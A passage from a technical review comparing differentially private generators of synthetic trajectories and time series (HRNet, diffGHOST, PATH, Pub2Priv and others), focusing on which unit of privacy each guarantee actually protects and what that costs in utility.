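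LSTM-TrajGAN takes a complete real trajectory as input. Buchholz and colleagues found in 2024 that, after the recommended amount of training on Foursquare data, its output was on average more than 800 m from the input. After ten times as much training, this distance fell to 183 m and the model reproduced every hour correctly, so its privacy depended on stopping training early.

The 2025 study proposes a private way to use such inputs. The method compresses each real trip, or its eight features, to eight numbers, limits the sum of their absolute values to 1 and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε. The scale includes a factor of 2 because the privacy unit is one trajectory under replacement, and replacing a trajectory can change its eight numbers by up to 2 in total. The guarantee covers the held-out trips used as inputs, while the training trips still need DP-SGD.

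At ε = 10, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 0.28, while the numbers have an average size of at most 0.125. The noise hides most of the original trip, which may explain why the inputs gave no clear benefit without DP-SGD. With DP-SGD, inputs made from whole trips worsened the diffusion model's JSD on Porto from 0.105 to 0.122 but improved it on GeoLife from 0.404 to 0.260. Buchholz and colleagues think that the noisy inputs mainly make training more stable, which matters more for small datasets.

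The guarantee for these inputs is somewhat stronger than stated, because the program used only 3,000 randomly chosen held-out trips. By the study's formula, this sampling reduces the trajectory-level ε from 10 to about 5.4 for Porto and 8.5 for GeoLife.

### From trajectories to people

A trajectory-level ε of 10 gives weak protection even to someone with a single trajectory, and most people in these datasets have many. GeoLife's 182 users average about 382 trajectories each in this version, with about 305 of those in the training data. Under group privacy, an ε of 10 for one trajectory becomes about 3,050 for the average user. If the nine most active people account for almost half of the trajectories, as in the original data, they average about 3,000 training trajectories each, which gives an ε of about 30,000.

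Even these figures overstate the protection, because they leave out δ. Under the generic conversion, the GeoLife δ of 6 × 10⁻⁶ grows to 0.13 for two trajectories and exceeds one for three. Porto's δ also exceeds one at three trips. The converted guarantee therefore gives no protection to anyone with three or more trajectories in the training data. The direct calculation for groups would give a finite ε at a sensible δ, but for 305 trajectories that ε would still be far too large to be useful.

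The unit in the GeoLife experiments is also smaller than it sounds, because each trajectory covers less than 17 minutes. Buchholz and colleagues explain in their 2024 review that they split recordings at every break of at least 60 seconds, kept one point every five seconds and cut off each piece after 200 points. They ended up with nearly four pieces for every recording in the original dataset, even though they removed all points outside central Beijing. If a phone loses its signal for a minute on the way to work, the commute becomes two units, and the trajectory-level guarantee covers each half separately.

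For Porto, as in the PrivTrace test, the trajectory-level guarantee fully covers a passenger's single ride but protects a driver's record far less. The 442 taxis averaged about 3,500 trips each, and about 2,800 of those are in the training data, so the group bound for a taxi is an ε of about 28,000. It would be higher for a driver who used several taxis. A regular passenger's guarantee is somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated without passenger IDs.

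Conditional models have an additional problem at user level. The study splits the data by trajectory, so one person's trips can be in both the training data and the inputs. The guarantees for the training data and the inputs cover different trips, but their privacy losses add up for that person.

### HRNet

In *HRNet*, Takagi, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a trajectory generator with DP-SGD. It gave better results than a GAN trained the same way, whose output had no practical use with or without privacy. Buchholz and colleagues knew of the GAN but not of HRNet, which also preceded their work. Takagi, Xiong and colleagues simplified the task by reducing each trajectory to the places where a person stayed for some time. Their network predicts the next place and the arrival time from the places visited so far.

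DP-SGD adds noise to every weight of a network, so larger networks tend to lose more utility. A standard design learns a separate set of weights for each cell on the map. HRNet instead starts from one set of numbers for the whole map and uses shared layers to derive a set for each quarter, then for each quarter of a quarter, and so on. For a 64 × 64 grid, this reduces the number of weights from 276,134 to 47,942. HRNet is also trained to predict the next place on coarser grids at the same time, which is easier despite the noise.

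Before training the network with DP-SGD, Takagi and colleagues prepare it using a noisy table of steps from 16 large regions to individual cells. As in PrivTrace, they divide each trajectory's counts by its length, so the sensitivity is 1. By their formula, the table uses only about 0.1 of a total ε of 2 for 10,000 trajectories on a 32 × 32 grid.

Both the table and the training protect one trajectory. In Peopleflow, a dataset of daily movements in Tokyo, a trajectory is one person's day, so this protection is user-level if each person appears on only one day. The GeoLife experiment used 10,000 trajectories from at most 182 people, an average of at least 55 per person. At a trajectory-level ε of 2, the group privacy bound for 55 trajectories has an ε of 110, and its δ already exceeds one for seven trajectories.

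The table shows errors at a trajectory-level ε of 2, measured by the JSD. The plain network is a standard design trained with DP-SGD.

| Method | First move, GeoLife | First move, Peopleflow | Distance travelled, GeoLife | Distance travelled, Peopleflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 0.212 | 0.309 | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| Plain network | 0.397 | 0.486 | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| PrivTrace | 0.245 | 0.431 | 0.048 | 0.018 |

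Takagi and colleagues claim that HRNet is clearly better on all metrics, but PrivTrace had lower errors for distance and diameter on Peopleflow. At a trajectory-level ε below 1, PrivTrace also sometimes predicted moves better. HRNet outperformed the plain network more consistently than it outperformed PrivTrace, which shows that a design made for noisy training can recover much of the lost utility.

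Some of that loss remains in practical tasks. At a trajectory-level ε of 3, HRNet predicted the next place in GeoLife correctly 23.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the plain network and 29.7% for the same network without privacy. A classifier trained on HRNet's synthetic trips recognised the means of transport in 58.3% of cases, compared with 78.2% for one trained on real trips. HRNet generates only a sequence of stays, so these results do not show whether a private network can also reproduce the routes between them.

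### Protection without an epsilon

Some developers avoid the utility loss of DP-SGD by looking for memorised trips and changing only the output where they find them. *diffGHOST* (Guépin, Cisse and colleagues, 2026) uses a VAE to group similar real trajectories into segments, then trains a diffusion model to generate new trajectories for each segment. It counts a synthetic trajectory as memorised if its nearest real neighbour is less than half as far away as the second nearest. If a segment produces too many memorised trajectories, *diffGHOST* adds noise to all of that segment's output.

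Of 100 randomly chosen segments, the test flagged 51 for GeoLife and 18 for simulated data. With the noise added, it flagged none. This is a useful improvement over unprotected diffusion models, which clearly copy some of their training data. But the amount of noise was chosen using the same test, and membership inference was left for future work.

diffGHOST does not provide differential privacy, so it has neither an ε nor a unit of privacy in the sense used here. Guépin and colleagues claim k-anonymity for the flagged segments, meaning that each trajectory is indistinguishable from a group of others. The group consists of trajectories rather than people. With 45,998 half-hour trajectories in 4,096 segments, a GeoLife segment contains about 11 on average, and all of them could be the same person's commute.

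The memorisation test has a similar weakness. If someone recorded the same commute on many days, a synthetic copy would be about equally close to several real trajectories. The test would not flag the copy, because its nearest neighbour would not be much closer than its second nearest.

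## Can a generator protect a person's whole record and remain useful?

Early neural generators for medical and network time series lost much of their utility even when they protected less than a person's whole record. RCGAN, which Esteban and co-authors presented in 2017 for medical data, combines a GAN with recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Privacy-Aware Time Series Synthesis via Public Knowledge Distillation* (2025) how Frigerio and co-authors used a GAN with a recurrent generator in 2019 to release synthetic sequences under differential privacy. As with other networks trained with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers a whole patient only if each patient supplies a single sequence.

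*Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (Rosenblatt, Liu and Ponomareva, 2026) reports that DoppelGANger, a 2020 GAN for network traffic and similar series, lost much of the correlation over time when its developers trained it with DP-SGD, even at a loose ε of 10.5 for one training example. It reports similar losses for NetShare, a 2022 GAN for network data.

Some researchers then returned to noisy counts. NetDPSyn (2024), which generates synthetic logs of network traffic, preserves some of the timing by adding the time since the previous record as an extra column and including that column in its noisy tables. It has only event-level privacy, so its ε covers one record, not everything a computer sent. Even for event-level privacy, the noise has to allow for changes in two records, because removing a packet also changes the gap before the next one.

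### Sampling users instead of trips

Kapp and colleagues' review describes DeepSynthesizer, a trajectory generator with user-level privacy that Yu developed in a 2019 thesis. The generator treats places like words in a sentence, and a recurrent network learns to predict the next place from the earlier ones. Every trip begins with a start symbol and ends with a stop symbol, so the network also learns where trips begin and end.

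Yu trained the network with user sampling, so a taxi driver with thousands of trips can change the weights no more in one step than someone with a single trip.

Yu compared the generator with earlier ones on trip diameters, pairs of start and end cells, and frequent patterns. The review gives no scores, so it does not show how much utility Yu's generator lost by protecting each user's whole record. Comparing the generators at equal ε would put Yu's at a disadvantage, because its ε covers everything a user contributed, while the ε of generators such as AdaTrace covers one trip.

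DeepSynthesizer protects a person's whole record but generates separate trips without times. An analyst could use these trips to study popular routes, but not to find out how often one person travels or whether people return to the same place every day.

### Writing a person's record as text

PATH (Private Autoregressive Trajectory Histories), which Rosenblatt and colleagues presented in February 2026, generates whole records autoregressively, meaning that each new row depends on the rows before it. Its unit of privacy is one user's full table, under the add-or-remove convention. Rosenblatt and colleagues believe they are the first to use a full table as the unit for private synthesis. Yu's generator and *DP-WHERE* had already protected everything a user contributed, but PATH also learns how the rows of a long history depend on each other.

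PATH first writes each user's table as text. For a hospital patient, the text lists the column names, followed by one numbered line per measurement, with entries such as "heartrate is 83.0". A program can turn text in this format back into a table.

In each epoch, PATH makes exactly one training example from each user's table. It picks a random split point, gives the model the rows before it and trains it to predict the rest. Sometimes the split comes before the first row, so the model also learns how to begin a table. Otherwise, PATH draws the split from the row positions that occur in the training data, so training covers the later stages of long histories. Each epoch uses a new split, so the model learns from many stages of the same history.

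Each patient's record is a single training example, so the guarantee is user-level. With 102,864 patients and batches of 256, an epoch has about 402 batches, and each patient appears in one of them. The noise needed to hide a patient is therefore the same whether the record has four rows or fifty.

Rosenblatt and colleagues used the one-billion- and four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of language models that Google had already trained on other data. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the existing weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients of fewer weights. The noise was still usually larger than the clipped gradients. They chose the learning rate and batch size on simulated data, so this tuning used none of the patients' privacy budget.

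Rosenblatt and colleagues describe their privacy accounting as if shuffling the users once per epoch were the same as drawing a new random sample of users for each batch. As in the earlier experiments on text, the stated ε may therefore not hold exactly for the shuffled batches.

After training, the model generates synthetic tables one row at a time, basing each row on the column names and the rows before it. A program checks each row for errors such as invalid dates, repairs what it can and ends the table if a row remains unreadable. Generating more tables does not weaken the privacy guarantee, so PATH can produce many more than it needs.

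Choosing the best synthetic tables uses part of the privacy budget because it uses the real data again. For each synthetic table, PATH counts how many real tables have it among their ten most similar, adds noise to the counts, and releases the synthetic tables with the highest noisy counts. Of the total user-level ε of 2, training uses 1.5 and selection uses 0.5.

### Why flattening fails

The usual way to synthesise histories with a generator for ordinary tables is to flatten them, placing all of a person's rows side by side in one wide row. Shorter histories have empty cells at the end. A history of 50 rows and 9 columns becomes one row of 450 columns. Each person then has one row, so the generator's row-level guarantee is also a user-level guarantee.

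Leading generators of this kind, such as AIM, measure noisy counts for one or a few columns at a time, called marginals, and build synthetic rows that match them. Flattening makes this much harder, since even ten readings of nine values each give 90 columns and 4,005 pairs. If a generator splits its privacy budget equally among marginals measured with Gaussian noise, the noise in each grows with the square root of their number, so measuring every pair would add about 63 times as much noise to each as measuring only one.

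A generator therefore has to leave out most pairs, and the obvious ones to keep are those of neighbouring measurements. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that keeping only these pairs can produce impossible histories even without noise. In a version of their example that uses places, half of all users go from Elm Street to the station and back, and the other half go from Mill Lane to the station and back. Counts of successive places show that everyone goes to the station and that half of the users then go to each street. A generator that uses only these counts sends half of its synthetic users home to a street they did not start from.

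A table linking the first place with the third would prevent the error, and AIM can choose such a table if its privacy budget allows. This is easy for a trajectory with three steps, but one with fifty has far more pairs of distant steps than any generator can measure within its budget.

Stacking all users' rows in one long table avoids the extra columns but loses the order of each person's rows. It also requires group privacy, which Rosenblatt and colleagues consider stronger than necessary because it protects every group of rows up to a certain size, even if the rows belong to different people.

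### Results for hospital patients

The main test used vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Besides AIM, Rosenblatt and colleagues tested a simpler method they call Direct, which measures every column and each pair of successive values of the same vital sign.

The distance score compares the distance from each synthetic table to the most similar table in the training data with the same distances for real patients outside the training data. The distance measure allows one series to run faster or slower than the other. The score is 0 if the two sets of distances have the same distribution and about 0.83 if they do not overlap. The transition error measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data in the chances of moving from one range of values to another between measurements. The single-column error is how far the synthetic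 values would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution of each vital sign.

The table shows results at a user-level ε of 2, with a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | Distance score | Transition error | Single-column error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.736 | 0.741 | 9.71 |
| Direct | 0.796 | 0.564 | 8.58 |
| PATH, 1 billion parameters | 0.432 | 0.363 | 2.92 |
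| PATH, 4 billion parameters | 0.289 | 0.387 | 3.30 |
| 10,000 real patients | 0.232 | 0.016 | 0.33 |

The larger PATH model's distance score was 61% lower than AIM's, and its transition error was 48% lower. Its transition error was also 31% lower than that of Direct, a stronger baseline for transitions because it measures them explicitly. PATH's distance score was close to that of a sample of real patients, but its transition error was 24 times as high as the sample's. Classifiers could distinguish most methods' synthetic tables from real ones almost perfectly.

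Flaws in the comparison may both hurt and help AIM and Direct. These methods were trained only on the first ten measurements of patients who had at least ten, although the median patient had seven. This restriction may explain some of their disadvantage. But Rosenblatt and colleagues also removed implausible values from the methods' output using limits taken from the real data, which a private release could not do.

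Much of AIM's single-column error also comes from how it prepares the data. AIM sorts values into bins, and one extreme entry can stretch a bin to cover values that no patient has. Its temperatures were off by 10.5 degrees on average, compared with 1.0 for the larger PATH model. Better bins might narrow this gap without changing the unit of privacy.

PATH's results hardly depended on the privacy budget. Its larger model had a transition error of 0.382 at a user-level ε of 0.5 and 0.375 at an ε of 10, while AIM's error fell from 0.907 to 0.624 over the same range. Privacy noise is therefore probably not the main source of PATH's remaining error. The published results do not include PATH without privacy, which would show how much of the error comes from the method itself.

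### Simulated patients and city complaints

AIM did better on some measures when the data were simpler. Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated patients who switch between hidden states, each with its own typical values. Because they knew the simulation's exact rules, they could calculate how likely each synthetic history was and compare these likelihoods with those of the simulated patients' histories.

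| Method, user-level ε = 2 | Single-column error | Transition error | Likelihood error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.43 | 0.52 | 374 |
| PATH, 1 billion parameters | 3.06 | 1.03 | 334 |
| PATH, 4 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.44 | 58 |
| 10,000 real histories | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

AIM reproduced individual columns more than twice as accurately as the larger PATH model, but many of its histories were very unlikely under the true rules. An analyst who needs only averages or distributions of single values might prefer AIM here, but the larger PATH model is clearly better for studying how patients change over time.

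The smaller PATH model did worse than AIM on both columns and transitions, although it had done well on the hospital data. The simulated columns had invented names such as "Glomozole", and Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect that the smaller model was pretrained on data similar to hospital records but on nothing like the simulated data. If so, PATH's success depends partly on how closely the data resemble the model's pretraining data.

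However, familiarity was not enough without fine-tuning. Rosenblatt and colleagues also gave ten real patient tables to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another Google model, and asked it to generate a new one. The resulting tables had a distance score of 0.789, worse than PATH's, and the ten patients had no formal privacy protection.

A third test used complaints and service requests to New York's 311 line, with one table per property. Rosenblatt and colleagues chose calls from October 2024 to August 2025, after Gemma 3's original training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The paper's appendix gives 118,510 properties after filtering, but its main text gives 342,959.

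The flattened methods could not handle these data, which include coordinates and many categories. At an ε of 10 for one property, the larger PATH model reproduced the map of calls across the city well. Its synthetic times of day were off by 0.87 hours on average, compared with 0.31 hours for a sample of real data. A classifier still gave a random synthetic table a higher score than a random real one about 95% of the time.

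Rosenblatt and colleagues call this guarantee user-level, but it protects a building rather than a person. A tenant's calls may be only part of a building's table, so removing them changes the table instead of deleting it. By the usual conversion from add-or-remove to replacement, the tenant's ε can be as high as 20. For someone who reported problems at five such buildings, ε could be as high as 100.

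### What did the larger unit cost?

Rosenblatt and colleagues did not train an event-level version of PATH, so their results do not show how much usefulness is lost by protecting a patient's whole record instead of a single row. The data had about 1.09 million rows, or 10.6 per patient. An event-level version would probably need less noise for the same ε, but that ε would cover only one of a patient's rows.

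Protecting whole records may have reduced usefulness only slightly in this case, since PATH did about as well at a user-level ε of 0.5 as at 10. The loss could be much larger in datasets with fewer people, such as GeoLife, which has 182 users, fewer than PATH puts in a single batch.

Long records are another open problem. Rosenblatt and colleagues kept only patients with 4 to 50 measurement times, which cut the dataset from 198,131 patients to 102,864. The longest excluded record had 1,144 measurement times. This filter works like a contribution bound that removes people instead of rows. It doesn't weaken the guarantee, because whether a patient stays in the data depends only on that patient's own record. But the synthetic data cannot represent the patients who were measured most often, who may also be unusually ill. In the hypothetical city, each user's full history of 5,000 points would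 be a hundred times as long as PATH's limit on the hospital data.

PATH also treats the distribution of table lengths as public when it chooses split points. If the distribution is not public, using it without noise violates the stated guarantee. This looks easy to fix with a noisy histogram of lengths that counts each patient once. With one bar for each length from 4 to 50 and a user-level ε of 0.1, the noise would be about 0.6% of the average count.

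PATH's privacy guarantee covers only the data used for fine-tuning. If a patient's information was already in Gemma 3's original training data, PATH's ε does not limit the risk that the model will reveal it. This is less of a concern for an organisation whose records have never been public, but its data may also be less similar to Gemma 3's original training data.

### One snapshot per person

Another way to protect a person is to collect less from them. In *Private Continuous-Time Synthetic Trajectory Generation via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Gu, Chien and Greenewald (2025) generate whole trajectories from data in which each person appears at only one moment. Their privacy guarantee covers a single data point at one time, so it is also a user-level guarantee as long as nobody appears twice.

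One example is children's check-ups. Suppose a clinic has measured the height and weight of many children at each age, but each child only once. The method uses these snapshots to estimate how a child might grow from year to year.

The algorithm starts with a cloud of artificial points for each time. In every round, it matches the points in each cloud with those in the next, favoring short moves overall. This is a form of optimal transport that leaves some randomness in the matches. The algorithm then moves the artificial points to fit both the matches and a random sample of the real data. Following the matches from one cloud to the next produces complete artificial trajectories.

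Only the step that fits the real data needs privacy protection. The algorithm clips the influence of each real point and adds Gaussian noise, as in DP-SGD. The noise also helps with optimisation, because the algorithm uses mean-field Langevin dynamics, which relies on random movement to find a good solution.

Gu and colleagues provide accuracy guarantees that become strong as the number of snapshots grows. The guarantees assume that everyone's movement combines a shared rule, based on current position and time, with random motion of a known strength. The experiments used artificial trajectories made from images of handwritten digits, so the method's usefulness for medical or mobility data is untested.

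The algorithm is likely to reproduce habits poorly. In the example with two streets, the snapshots show half of the users on each street, then everyone at the station, then half on each street again. They would look the same if everyone went home to the wrong street. No algorithm could distinguish these cases using only the snapshots, and this one would send about half of its synthetic users to the wrong home. PATH could learn the difference because it trains on whole histories.

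An agency that already has full histories could keep one random point per person. In the hypothetical city, this would reduce 50 million points to 10,000, or about 417 for each hour of the day. The snapshot method is therefore most attractive when an organisation has not yet collected the data, or can observe each person only once.

### Learning the shared part from public data

Public information can explain some of what happens in private records. Households use more electricity on cold days, and investment accounts tend to follow the stock market. Liu and colleagues use such connections in Pub2Priv, their generator of private time series.

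Pub2Priv first trains a network to fill in hidden values in public weather and stock-market data, which teaches it how public series develop and relate to each other. Pub2Priv then freezes this network and uses its output to guide a diffusion model, which trains on the private series with DP-SGD. Training on the public data uses none of the privacy budget, so the private training can focus on what weather or prices do not explain.

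Liu and colleagues report a better balance of privacy and utility than existing methods achieve in finance, energy and commodity trading. Public data probably help most with patterns that many people share. Weather records, for example, can help explain why a whole city uses more electricity one evening, but not why one household is away every other weekend.

The unit of privacy is one time series, and Liu and colleagues assume that each series represents one private entity, such as a household. The guarantee covers a household's whole record if the household has only one series, but only a single day if a developer cuts a year of readings into daily series.

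The public data must also not reveal private facts when combined with the private data. The weather in a village is public, but whether a particular customer lives there may not be. A generator that used the exact list of local weather series linked to customers could reveal where they live, because the privacy guarantee covers only the private series.

### Judging privacy by distance

Many developers of time-series generators avoid choosing a privacy unit and instead measure how far the synthetic series are from the real ones. Amorim, Cerqueira and colleagues take this approach in *Benchmarking Synthetic Time Series Generation Methods for Privacy-Preserving Forecasting* (August 2026), which compares generators on 3,908 series from forecasting competitions. They trained the same forecasting network on each generator's output and tested it on real data.

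The table shows some of the results, with forecasting errors for the largest dataset and average ranks across all seven. Lower is better for both.

| Training data | Forecasting error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 0.718 | 2.21 |
| Originals with small random changes (Jitter) | 0.726 | 3.64 |
| Grasynda-P | 0.736 | 6.00 |
| TimeVAE, a variational autoencoder | 0.809 | 9.71 |
| TSDiff, a diffusion model | 0.906 | 12.00 |
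| Originals with heavy Laplace noise | 1.224 | 13.43 |

Data closer to the originals generally gave better forecasts. Jitter did best among the alternatives because it hardly changes the series, but for the same reason it offers little privacy. The method with heavy Laplace noise had a nominal ε of 1 and scaled its noise to the length of the whole series, about 107 values on average. Amorim and colleagues do not consider this method formally private because they took the limits on the values from the data.

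The method that gave poor forecasts publishes a heavily noised copy of each series, because the noise has to hide one person's entire record in that person's own copy. PATH learns from many people together and publishes no counterpart to any one of them, so it needs much less noise to hide each person's influence. The poor forecasts therefore do not show that protecting a whole series must ruin it.

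Amorim and colleagues developed Grasynda-P as a compromise. The original Grasynda sorts the values of one series into ranges, counts the moves between ranges and generates a new series from these counts. The new series can repeat exact values from the real one. Grasynda-P averages the moves with those of the most similar series and draws values from a smooth curve instead. This improves the distance scores, but each synthetic series still has one real series as its main source. If the program averages five series, a fifth of the pattern of moves comes directly from that one person's series, without any noise.

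The benchmark measures privacy by the average distance from each released series to the closest original, and by the ratio of that distance to the distance to the second-closest original. A high ratio means no single original stands out as the source. Neither measure requires defining the unit of privacy, so the ratio, like the memorisation test in diffGHOST, can miss a near copy if one person contributed several similar series.

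Distances can mislead even when each person has only one series. If a generator shifted a household's electricity readings by a few hours, the result could be far from the original by this measure but still reveal the household's routine. Averaging the distances can also hide rare failures. The largest dataset has 1,428 series, so an exact copy of one person's series would lower the average by only about 0.07% if all the others were equally far from their closest originals.
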